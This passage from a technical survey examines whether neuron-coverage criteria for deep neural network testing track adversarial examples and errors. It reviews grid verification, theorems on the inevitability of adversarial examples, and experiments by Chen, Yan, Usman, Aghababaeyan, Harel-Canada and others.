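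Their small example shows what goes wrong with coarser ones. They trained a network to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, with more than 99% accuracy. Around the point (3.59, 1.11) they checked a grid of nine points, one unit apart. All nine had the same class, although the region contained points of the other class. They then found one of these using a finer set of points derived from the first hidden layer. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same two general weaknesses of the method: a grid that is too coarse misses violations, and a fine one produces too many states to search.

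Digital images have a finest grid, because each pixel has only 256 possible values. At that resolution every cell holds a single image, so a passed test cannot share its cell with an adversarial example. But there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images of MNIST size, too many to check one by one. Huang and colleagues therefore restrict the search to selected neurons. On MNIST they could check the whole network when they allowed changes to at most 40 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they allowed up to 150, they found a change of class for most images. A "safe" result covers only the chosen changes, which are a small part of what an attacker could do.

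Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the Lipschitz condition directly. They lay a grid of evenly spaced points around an image and require, for every grid point,

diagonal of a grid cell ≤ 2 × margin / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the score for the network's answer and L₂ the largest constant among the other classes. This is the condition derived above with the test at the centre of its region, where half the diameter is enough. If it holds, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most half a diagonal.

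They search the grid as a game in which one player chooses a group of pixels and the other changes a pixel within it. The search produces upper and lower bounds that converge on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. However, the search time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the gap between the bounds can stay wide. For one handwritten 4, they found an adversarial example at a distance of 2.84 and proved that there was none within 0.012, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels. The method did not determine whether there were any adversarial examples between these two distances, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

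### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

All this concerns a given network. But every network may have adversarial examples near most inputs, in which case no choice of cells would help. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that every network does have them for certain kinds of data.

Their simplest theorem places the data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere then has at least half of the area. An isoperimetric inequality, which compares the size of a set with the size of its surroundings, shows that widening such a set by a distance ε covers at least as much as widening a half-sphere by ε. In high dimensions this is almost everything. Only the remaining points are safe from a change of size ε. Let V be the highest density of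 the class, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or lies within ε of a different answer is then at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.0125 · V. If the class is spread evenly (V = 1), almost 99% of its members are vulnerable, whatever the classifier. The guarantee disappears at V = 80, so the theorem can fail to apply to a class confined to an eightieth of the sphere. Real images of one kind occupy a far smaller share of the space of possible images than that.

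Shafahi and colleagues recognise this limit and show that dimension alone doesn't cause the vulnerability. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels raises the dimension but doesn't change the best achievable robustness, apart from the scale of the distances. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of dimensions, which they attribute partly to the photographs' greater variety. Their definition of an adversarial example is broad, since it includes any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the point's correct label is different too.

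The opposite result holds when the classes are well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers two classes whose members are always at least 2r apart. A suitable classifier can then use

f(x) = (distance to the nearest B − distance to the nearest A) / 2r

and answer A when f is positive. On any member of A, f is at least 1. Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, and it stays positive for any move shorter than r. The classifier is perfectly accurate and has no adversarial examples within that distance. By the margin condition, any cell that contains a natural input and has a diameter below r is then safe. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it.

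Which theorem better describes real images is partly an empirical question. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how strongly the geometry of real data sets limits robustness, and concluded that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, so more robust ones remain possible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring the volume that image classes occupy. They enclosed each class in a box and found that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. With volumes that small, the inevitability bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The estimates are rough, because most images in many classes were altered copies of a few hundred originals, but the bound is so far below zero that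 this hardly matters.

They then attacked 192 trained networks and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one model that sorts photographs of seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 1.74 millionths at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.17 millionths at 400 × 400. Real networks have the weakness that the theorem predicts, even in conditions where the theorem doesn't apply. They consider it an open question whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some support to design as the cause, since it derives adversarial examples for image networks with random weights, which don't depend on any data.

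Another argument needs no assumption about how images are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) starts from the errors that a network makes when random noise is added to an image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. An isoperimetric inequality for such noise guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, although a typical copy of a 784-pixel image is 2.8 away from the original. The inequality guarantees nothing about the original image. A rougher estimate, which assumes that a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers, would also put the nearest error 0.23 away from the original. In two examples, an attack found errors at distances of 0.159 and 0.189, where this flat-boundary model predicted 0.081 and 0.246. A tester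 who samples at random around an image could thus see 99 passes in 100 even though at least half of the samples have an error close by. Small adversarial changes to noisy images are therefore hard to avoid while networks make occasional errors in noise, and reducing those errors is a possible remedy.

### What "inherently" can mean

The word "inherent" has a precise use in this literature. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes an "inherent upper bound" on the robustness that any model can achieve on a given problem. Vulnerability in this sense comes from the data, so a coverage criterion could neither cause nor remove it. Shafahi and colleagues call the general question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how distance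 is measured. Nobody has shown that the limit for natural images is low enough to force adversarial examples into every cell.

A criterion can also be vulnerable in itself, if full coverage can leave adversarial examples undetected. One counterexample is enough to show this, and the two-neuron network is a counterexample for neuron coverage, safety coverage, and KMNC with any number of sections. Discretisation doesn't make this flaw unavoidable. A criterion that counted a cell as covered only when the margin condition held and the test passed would rule out adversarial examples in every covered cell where the correct label doesn't change. For an unrestricted image network, this criterion would need far more cells than anyone could test, though a smaller Lipschitz constant can reduce the number.

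## Experiments that compare test suites

To support their criteria, Ma et al. and Kim et al. added adversarial examples to natural images and measured coverage again. Coverage can't fall when a suite grows, so the rise they reported could have come from the new tests being adversarial or simply from there being more tests. Chen et al. tried to separate these explanations on ResNet20. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs at random into two halves. The first half alone had a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding the second half raised it to 64.50%, and adding 5,000 adversarial examples from the C&W attack instead raised it to 63.83%.

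Ordinary photographs therefore added 6.0 points and adversarial ones added 5.3. The result comes from a single split of one data set, and Chen and colleagues don't say which photographs they attacked. If they attacked the first half, the comparison favours the natural images, because C&W changes a picture as little as possible, and the altered copy probably reaches many of the same sections as the original. Still, a tester who saw only the rise from 58.53% to 63.83% would have credited the attack with an effect that adding ordinary photographs also produces. Any comparison of test suites has to rule out the possibility that the extra coverage comes simply from adding more inputs, including comparisons that use text inputs or score the suites with NLC.

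### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, which kept the number of tests fixed and took more than six months to compute. They used nine pairs of data set and network: six image classifiers (one for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10, one for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet), two networks that predict a steering angle from a road image, and one that recognises spoken words. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites at each of three sizes: 100, 500 and 1,000 tests. Each suite mixed tests from the natural test set with adversarial examples in random proportions, ranging from almost all natural to almost all adversarial.

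They measured the relation with Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n suites by coverage, rank them again by their share of adversarial examples, and let d be the difference between a suite's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 500 suites, a correlation beyond about ±0.09 is statistically significant at the 5% level, although one of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate up to 0.7 and strong up to 0.9.

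The nine pairs and their attacks give 29 combinations. For KMNC, the correlation was negative in 13, not significant in 9, weakly positive in 6 and moderately positive in only 1. On ResNet20 it ranged from −0.33 to −0.62, so suites with more natural photographs tended to have higher coverage. Suite size made no obvious difference.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a point from the 2019 critique, that adversarial examples are widely distributed in the regions where natural inputs lie. But the result doesn't fit the critique's other claim, that natural inputs are sparse, when that claim is applied to the sections KMNC counts. If natural inputs were sparse among those sections and adversarial examples were spread over all of them, replacing natural inputs with adversarial ones would raise the score, and it usually doesn't. The sparsity claim may still hold for joint cells, which KMNC does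 not count.

SNAC did best of the five structural criteria, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation in 5 of the 29 combinations and a weak one in 9. Much of this correlation came from one attack, FGSM. On ResNet20 the correlation was 0.72 for FGSM, but 0.14 for both C&W and BIM and 0.06 for JSMA. According to Chen and colleagues, FGSM isn't designed to keep the change small, as the other three attacks are, so it more often pushes neurons beyond their training range. All four attacks are meant to cause wrong answers, so SNAC seems to respond to how much an input has changed rather than to the error. On the two ImageNet networks, the correlation was only 0.00 and 0.04 even for FGSM.

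Results from the steering networks give further reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues attacked these networks in two ways, by blocking out parts of the road image and by changing its brightness. On the Dave network, SNAC's correlation was 0.53 with the share of blocked images and −0.65 with the share of images whose brightness was changed. If SNAC responded to errors as such, both correlations should be positive.

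Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it only once, on VGG-16 (a CIFAR-10 classifier) with the C&W attack and 200 suites of 1,000 tests. Its correlation with the share of adversarial examples was clearly negative, at −0.54. Random suites are a poor trial for this criterion, though, because it scores pairs of tests between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign, and two unrelated photographs will rarely form such a pair. Sun and colleagues' search constructs these pairs deliberately, so the −0.54 is weak evidence about the suites it produces.

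### When surprise coverage works

Surprise coverage did much better on some networks. LSC had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the share of adversarial examples for all four attacks on LeNet-5. The correlation was 0.80 on the speech network, 0.54 to 0.71 on ResNet20 and 0.71 to 0.99 on the steering networks, but it never exceeded 0.31 on the remaining four networks. DSC was less reliable. Its correlations were moderate or strong and positive only on LeNet-5 and the speech network, and they were between −0.69 and −0.74 on ResNet-32, the CIFAR-100 classifier.

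Chen and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. On VGG-16, many adversarial examples were more surprising than natural images, but their surprise values were so close together that they fell into very few ranges. Suppose the ranges are one unit wide, 500 natural images have values spread between 0 and 300, and 500 adversarial examples have values between 640 and 645. The values clearly separate the two groups, but the discretisation discards this difference, and the adversarial examples cover at most five ranges.

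On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the surprise values themselves hardly differed. Both kinds of surprise compare an input with the training data of the class that the network predicts. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks predict the wrong class for 29% to 35% of natural images, so the comparison often uses training data from the wrong class.

The results also depend heavily on U, the upper bound of the surprise scale. Chen and colleagues first set U to the largest value among all test inputs, as the criterion's inventors suggested to them, so every test counted. In a further trial on four networks, they lowered U until the most surprising 10% of inputs were above it and no longer counted. The LSC correlation for FGSM dropped from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet20. Of the 32 correlations in this trial, 27 were negative.

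This is probably because adversarial examples made up much of the excluded tenth, so a suite with more of them had fewer tests left to count. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which surprising inputs are irrelevant. That decision can reverse the result, and no guide exists for making it.

### A later version with different results

The same group redid the study and reached more positive conclusions in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020). (The date is that of the preprint it replaced; the retitled version appeared in 2023.) The paper opens with the same demonstration on different data. On LeNet-5, 5,000 MNIST images had a KMNC of 61.53%. Adding 5,000 more natural images raised it to 68.77%, and adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to 65.87%.

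Each suite in the main experiment has 800 tests, of which the network gets between 0% and 70% wrong. The tests it gets right are all natural, and those it gets wrong come from a pool of natural errors supplemented with adversarial examples. Every suite for a classifier includes all classes. The study covers ten pairs of data set and network, including a newsgroup text classifier, but omits ImageNet, where surprise coverage had done badly. Four image classifiers appear in both versions, and their correlations for the C&W attack are as follows.

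| Network and data set | KMNC, first → later version | SNAC | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.27 → −0.94 | 0.38 → −0.37 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.46 → 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 → −0.95 | 0.07 → −0.22 | 0.04 → 0.58 | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | −0.49 → −0.75 | 0.14 → −0.05 | 0.68 → 0.87 | −0.34 → 0.36 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.24 → −0.51 | −0.01 → −0.11 | −0.16 → 0.51 | −0.74 → −0.49 |

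Surprise coverage improves on all four, while KMNC and SNAC get worse. On LeNet-5, KMNC's correlation changes from weakly positive to almost perfectly negative, even though the data, attack and number of sections are the same. Yan and colleagues explain the negative correlation by saying that as the share of errors grows, more neuron outputs fall near the ends of the training range, so the tests cover only a few sections. That doesn't explain why the first version found a positive correlation.

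Several things changed between the two versions. The group wrote its own code for KMNC in the first version but started from code supplied by the criterion's inventors in the later one. It also built the suites differently and used different networks (VGG-16 was 96% accurate in the first version and 87% in the later one). Yan and colleagues don't say which change reversed the sign. Until that is known, neither KMNC figure for LeNet-5 deserves much weight, though both count against the idea that high KMNC reliably indicates a suite rich in errors.

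The high figures for surprise coverage also need careful interpretation. LeNet-5 misclassifies only 128 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, while a suite with the maximum share of errors contains 560 errors. Nearly all the errors are therefore adversarial, and all the correctly classified images are natural. A correlation of 0.97 shows that attacked digits look unusual beside the training data, but not that surprise coverage would pick out digits that LeNet-5 misclassifies without an attack.

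The later version is more positive mostly because it found that some coverage measures rise with the number of classes in a test suite. Yan and colleagues built suites of 800 tests, half of them errors, from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the classes. NC and top-k coverage rose with the number of classes, with correlations from 0.65 to 1.00 for NC. Each correlation uses only ten points, the median coverage at each step, which makes high values easier to reach. NBC, SNAC and surprise coverage showed no consistent rise.

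They then repeated the main experiment with suites drawn from only a tenth of the classes, which on MNIST means a single digit. On LeNet-5 with C&W, the correlation with the share of errors rose from −0.05 to 0.72 for NC and from −0.94 to 0.79 for KMNC. Their plausible explanation is that the neurons that respond to threes are mostly inactive in a suite of zeros, so a zero that the network mistakes for a three activates some of them and raises coverage. In a suite with all ten digits, real threes have already activated those neurons, so the error adds no coverage.

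Yan and colleagues conclude that NC, KMNC, top-k coverage and importance-driven coverage are useful for generating errors when the starting images come from only a few classes. Importance-driven coverage counts combinations of value ranges for only the most influential neurons. In a trial on LeNet-5 with 200 starting images, a search guided by NC found more errors when the images came from fewer classes. They don't report the same search without the coverage goal, so the images themselves may account for the difference. The conclusion also has limited practical value for judging a finished suite, because a tester can see from the labels that a suite contains only zeros, without measuring any neurons.

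### Replacing a few tests at a time

Usman and colleagues also kept the number of tests fixed, but most of their coverage scores rose when they replaced clean images with adversarial examples. Their tool, DNNCov, computes 14 scores: NC at four thresholds, KMNC and top-k coverage at two settings each, NBC, SNAC, and sign-sign coverage with its three variants. They started with 1,000 clean MNIST test images and replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of them with FGSM examples, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy on the suite fell from 98.2% to 88.5%, and ten of the 14 scores rose. The exceptions were NC at three of its thresholds and a sign-sign variant that was already at 100%.

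The size of these rises is hard to judge, because Usman and colleagues plot

(coverage − coverage of the clean suite) / (largest change − smallest change)

separately for each score. A score that climbs by a tenth of a point gets the same top value as one that climbs by thirty points. Their counts of how many tests reached each cell are more informative. In the clean suite, almost no test pushed a neuron above its training range. With 100 FGSM images in the suite, the region above the range that tests reached most often had 69 hits, averaged over five repetitions. A single neuron thus went beyond its training range on about two thirds of the attacked images.

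This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for the same attack and data set. For FGSM on LeNet-5, all five of their structural criteria had positive correlations, from 0.13 for NC to 0.56 for SNAC. But for C&W on the same network, NC's correlation was −0.10 and NBC's was only 0.03. Usman and colleagues chose an easy data set and an attack that makes large changes, both of which favour the criteria.

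The two designs can also give different results when the underlying facts are the same. Imagine a neuron with 2,000 sections, where natural tests land at random in the lower 1,000 and adversarial ones at random in the upper 1,000. For a suite of 1,000 tests, the expected coverage is:

| Share of adversarial tests | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 32% |

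Coverage is highest for the mixed suite, because few tests in either half repeat cells that half has already reached. When up to 10% of the tests are replaced, as in Usman and colleagues' experiment, coverage rises steadily. Over the whole range from 0% to 100%, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, coverage rises and then falls, so the rank correlation is about zero. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with adversarial examples reaching many cells that natural images miss, while a correlation of −0.94 is hard to reconcile with that.

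Neither experiment included harmless perturbations. Random noise of up to 0.30 per pixel might push as many neurons out of range as FGSM does. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether SNAC rose because the images caused errors or because they were noisy.

Usman and colleagues' other two trials suggest that coverage reflects the variety of a test suite rather than the errors it exposes. In one, they compared suites of 800 clean images, each suite drawn from one, two, three, five, seven or ten of the digit classes. Eleven of the 14 coverage scores were highest with all ten digits, while the network's accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 97.5%. Coverage rose although the tests exposed no more errors, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding about classes.

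In the other trial, an attacker had planted a backdoor in the network by stamping a white square on 600 of the 60,000 training images, so that the network would read any digit with the square as a seven. As stamped images replaced up to 10% of the test suite, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, almost exactly as in the FGSM trial. But only five of the scores rose (KMNC at both settings, top-k coverage at one setting, NBC and SNAC), and four fell. If these criteria measured errors, their scores should have changed in much the same way in both trials, because the suites had nearly the same number of errors.

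### Natural errors

Chen and colleagues also built suites from natural inputs alone. Across their nine pairs and seven criteria, 45 of 61 correlations between coverage and the share of errors were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative, and none reached moderate strength. They attribute these results to the small number of natural errors, which leaves the suites with nearly equal shares of errors.

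Random suites contain similar numbers of errors even when errors are common. VGG-19, one of the ImageNet networks tested, gets about 35% of natural images wrong. A random suite of 1,000 images contains 353 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15, so about 95% of suites have between 323 and 382. Even a criterion that tracked errors well would have little difference to detect. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the share of errors could range from that of natural images to almost 100%.

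In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used natural inputs, but questioned whether errors were the right thing to count. In a preliminary trial, they found no significant correlation between the error rate and any of their measures. They suspected that repeated errors were hiding the relation, since a single bug could make a network misread a hundred sevens as ones, which would count as a hundred errors.

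A network has no faulty line of code to point to, so they estimated its faults by grouping errors:

1. They ran the training and test images through the network and collected every image it got wrong.
2. They described each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, here a separate network trained on ImageNet, and added the correct class and the predicted class.
3. They compressed the descriptions with UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together.
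4. They looked for dense groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and counted each group as one fault. They discarded errors that belonged to no group.

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this reduced 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images to 85 faults. Across their six pairs of data set and network, the number of faults ranged from 85 to 187. Their networks made unusually many natural errors, which helps the statistical analysis. This LeNet-5, for example, was only 88% accurate, about ten percentage points lower than the one Chen and colleagues used.

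Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked that a group behaves like a fault by trying to repair it. They retrained a network on its original data plus 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15%. Over the ten largest groups, ResNet20 got an average of 69% of these images right, all of which it had got wrong before. It also got 30% right in the other groups, which were not used in retraining. A second network reached 67% and 28%. The groups are therefore not arbitrary, but they aren't entirely separate faults, since repairing one also fixes more than a quarter of the images in the others.

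As an alternative to coverage they proposed diversity measures, which use only the images and need no access to the tested network. The best of these, geometric diversity, also starts from VGG-16 features. Let V be a table with one row of features for each image in the suite. Then

diversity = det(V · Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is 1. For two similar images with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), it is 0.01. Adding a near-copy makes the shape almost flat, so repetition lowers the score.

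They drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 and correlated every measure with the number of faults. For four of the pairs (two networks on MNIST and one each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), geometric diversity had a positive correlation at every size, between 0.25 and 0.39. The coverage criteria showed no stable pattern. On LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, NBC had a correlation of −0.30 with suites of 100 and 0.32 with suites of 200, both significant. Testing seven coverage criteria on these four pairs at five sizes gives 140 correlations, and about seven would be significant by chance alone. Top-k coverage came closest to a real effect. On the CIFAR-10 network, its correlation was 0.27 to 0.36 at three sizes but zero with suites of 1,000.

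Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage has no correlation with faults in natural suites and that geometric diversity far outperforms it. The first claim is a little too strong. With 60 suites, a correlation must exceed about 0.25 to be significant, so an experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about one time in three. The advantage of diversity is consistent but modest. All its correlations on these four pairs are weak by Chen and colleagues' scale, and the strongest accounts for about 15% of the variation in ranks.

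Diversity may also have had an advantage because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to score the suites and to define the faults. They recognised a related risk that a diverse suite might cover more clusters of any kind, whether or not the clusters contain errors. To check this, they clustered the entire test set, including correctly classified images, and correlated the number of these clusters in a suite with its number of faults. None of the eight correlations was both positive and significant. This makes the simplest version of the concern unlikely, but the results might still differ for faults defined without VGG-16.

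### What random suites can and cannot show

Weak correlations also occur in conventional software. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and a test suite's effectiveness once suite size was fixed. Code coverage is still useful for finding untested code, and a correlation over random suites does not measure that use.

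Suppose a program has 51 rarely used lines, and one of them contains a bug that appears whenever the line runs. Each random suite reaches each of these lines with the same probability, independently of the others. All the suites run the remaining lines, so coverage differs only by the number of rare lines reached. The ordinary correlation between coverage and finding the bug is then

1 / √51 ≈ 0.14

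Chen and colleagues would call this correlation weak, and with 60 suites it would probably not be statistically significant. Yet a tester who writes tests until every line has run is certain to find the bug. The correlation is low because most differences in coverage between random suites come from the 50 harmless lines.

The experiments in this section therefore test only whether, of two suites of the same size from the same source, the one with higher coverage contains more errors. For structural criteria and natural inputs, it generally does not, or the difference is too small to matter. KMNC and NC are thus not reliable for choosing the better of two random samples.

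A high correlation can also mislead. In suites restricted to a tenth of the classes, NC rises with the number of errors because the misclassified inputs activate neurons that images of other classes would also activate. Adding correctly classified images of those other classes would raise coverage by the same amount without revealing any errors.

The 51-line program example also depends on homogeneity, since every test that runs the faulty line reveals the bug. Inputs that put a neuron's output in the same section of its range may not all reveal a fault, so a tester who deliberately covers every section could still find none. Experiments with random suites can't show how often this happens, because their tests weren't chosen to reach uncovered sections.

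## Experiments that use coverage to generate tests

Unlike random suites, test generators target uncovered neurons. They change existing inputs to raise coverage and report the errors they find. The 2019 critique attributes most of those errors to the adversarial search built into the tools. Only some of the studies checked this by running the same search without a coverage goal.

### DeepXplore's two goals

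DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, starts from an input that several networks assign to the same class. Take three networks, one of which the tool picks at random as its target. It then changes the input in small steps to increase

A(x) + B(x) − λ₁ · C(x) + λ₂ · n(x)

A, B and C are the three networks' confidence in the original class, where C is the target network's. n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much priority the tool gives to fooling the target and activating the neuron, respectively.

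The term −λ₁ · C(x) is effectively an adversarial attack, because maximizing it lowers the network's confidence in its current answer, as FGSM does. Suppose the tool could either lower C by 0.2 while raising n by 0.1, or leave C alone and raise n by 0.5. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the first option adds 0.21 to the sum and the second adds 0.05, so the tool would choose to lower the network's confidence. With λ₂ = 1, the options add 0.30 and 0.50, so it would choose to activate the neuron instead.

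DeepXplore saves an input when the networks disagree about it, whether or not the chosen neuron became active. Coverage can therefore influence the path of the search, but not whether an input is saved. It has little influence even on the path when the tool imitates a change in lighting, because the tool may then only add the same amount to every pixel or subtract it. The coverage term can at most change whether a step brightens or darkens the image.

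Pei and colleagues expected a smaller λ₂ to produce more disagreements. This fits their MNIST run, in which the coverage goal reduced disagreements.

### A fuzzer without an attack

A fuzzer tests software with a stream of small random changes to known inputs. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe DeepHunter, which does this for image classifiers. It begins with a queue of correctly classified images and repeats four steps:

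1. It picks an image from the queue, favouring images it has picked less often.
2. It makes mutants of the image by changing its contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating it.
3. It runs each mutant through the network and reports an error if the answer has changed.
4. If the answer is unchanged and the mutant reaches a new cell, it adds the mutant to the queue. It discards the rest.

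DeepHunter doesn't follow a gradient towards a wrong answer, so the critique's objection is weaker against it than against DeepXplore. But DeepHunter checks mutants for errors before it considers coverage, and it uses coverage only to choose which of the mutants that caused no error to mutate further.

Xie and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4, starting from 500 MNIST digits. Without coverage guidance, it found 390 errors. With guidance, it found 1,124 errors using KMNC, 1,743 using NBC, 1,858 using SNAC, 2,032 using top-k coverage and 2,096 using NC. This is the best evidence for guidance, since the unguided run had the same number of iterations.

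It still doesn't show that coverage helped. A network might misread a digit only after three rounds of blurring. A fuzzer that always returns to the original image will rarely produce that version, while one that saves mutants the network still reads correctly can blur the same digit repeatedly. Any rule for saving mutants would allow this, even saving them at random. Xie and colleagues don't say whether their unguided run saved any.

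The result for NC is especially hard to attribute to coverage. Each mutant that raises NC must activate at least one new neuron, and LeNet-4 has only 148 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count, so NC guidance could add at most 148 mutants to the 500 original digits. One variant of the fuzzer found 2,030 errors while picking images from the queue with equal probability, which means it would have used the added mutants in less than a quarter of its iterations. If the original digits produced errors at the unguided rate, the added mutants must have produced them at about twenty times that rate. This is possible, since the added mutants may lie close to the decision boundary, but the unguided run may also have differed in some other way.

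The rule for picking images also mattered. With NC as the guide in every run, searches using two rules that favour the newest images, taken from the tools TensorFuzz and DeepTest, found only 680 and 677 errors. With KMNC as the guide, searches using these rules reached lower coverage than the random search.

### Adding a coverage goal to an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, approached the question from the other side. They took two standard attacks and added a coverage goal of adjustable strength. One was C&W, for which they minimised

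α · loss + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ div(outₗ, U)

where δ is the change to the image and the loss falls as the network approaches a wrong answer. The last term is the new one. For each chosen layer l, it measures how far the neuron outputs are from a uniform distribution U, in which all neurons are equally active. A large λ therefore pushes the attack to wake inactive neurons. They used the same term with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps like FGSM's and keeps every pixel within a fixed limit of its original value.

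They attacked eight networks: four that classify MNIST digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. In all, they generated 2,095 suites of 100 images, varying the attack's settings, the layers and λ.

In this design, the coverage goal reduced the number of errors. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average with λ = 0 and 53% with λ = 1, and the rate kept falling as λ grew, to 35% at λ = 100,000.

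Two things limit how far these results generalise. First, the added term is a proxy for NC and often raised it only slightly. At a threshold of 0.2, NC rose by an average of 17% of its original value, but by only 4% on ResNet56. At a threshold of 0.75, it fell by 16% on one of the steering networks. Second, each starting image produces only one attacked image, so a search gets no credit for finding several different errors from the same image.

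Harel-Canada and colleagues argue mainly from 64 correlations between NC and attack success, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only 2 were strongly positive (at least 0.7), while 33 were negative and 8 had no value, probably because the success rate never varied. The researchers conclude that higher NC leads to fewer defects. The falling success rate is better evidence for this than the correlations, which don't support it on their own. For both attacks, the average correlation is within 0.1 of zero at every threshold above 0. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, so NC rose with attack success there.

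### Less natural images and unbalanced answers

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how the coverage goal affected the images, using two scores. The Inception Score is high when a classifier trained on ImageNet classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of the generated images with those of the originals, and a low value means they are similar. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so they calculated them only for the photographs and road images.

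Again there were 64 correlations, and only one supported the idea that higher NC goes with natural images. On one steering network attacked with PGD, NC at a threshold of 0.2 had a correlation of −0.89 with the Inception Score and 0.97 with FID. The paper says that increasing NC "invariably increases FID", but 8 of its 32 correlations with FID are negative. Higher NC still generally goes with less natural images.

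Their last measure was the balance of the network's answers. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the suite that the network assigns to each of C classes, then

evenness = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log C

which is 1 if all classes are equally common and 0 if the network gives the same answer every time. Here the correlations are kinder to NC than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only 3 of 64 were strongly positive, but 21 were negative, fewer than the positive ones.

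A separate trial on MNIST makes the case for bias more clearly. Eights activate more neurons than most digits do, and sixes the fewest. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 digits, 30 of each kind, and attacked them with the coverage goal. NC rose by about 40%, and the network now read 45% of the images as eights. The cheapest way to wake more neurons was apparently to make every digit look more like an 8. (They give an evenness of 0.26 for this suite. With ten classes, a suite in which one class has 45% of the answers can't score below 0.30, so one of the two figures is wrong.)

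### Studies that favour guidance

*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports the most interesting positive result. Its tool, ADAPT, picks ten neurons, changes the image along the gradient that raises their outputs, and keeps the new image if it adds coverage and stays close to the original. The objective has no term for fooling the network. To pick neurons, ADAPT scores each one by a weighted sum of 29 yes-or-no features, such as its position in the network or how often tests have activated it. It learns the weights by periodically combining the sets that produced the most coverage and adding a little noise.

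Lee and colleagues gave every tool the same time: ten minutes per image on small networks and an hour per image on large ones. They counted both the errors and the distinct wrong labels. If the network calls a thousand variants of one dog image a coyote, those variants add only one label to the second count. These are the results with NC for 20 digits on LeNet-4 and 10 photographs on VGG-19.

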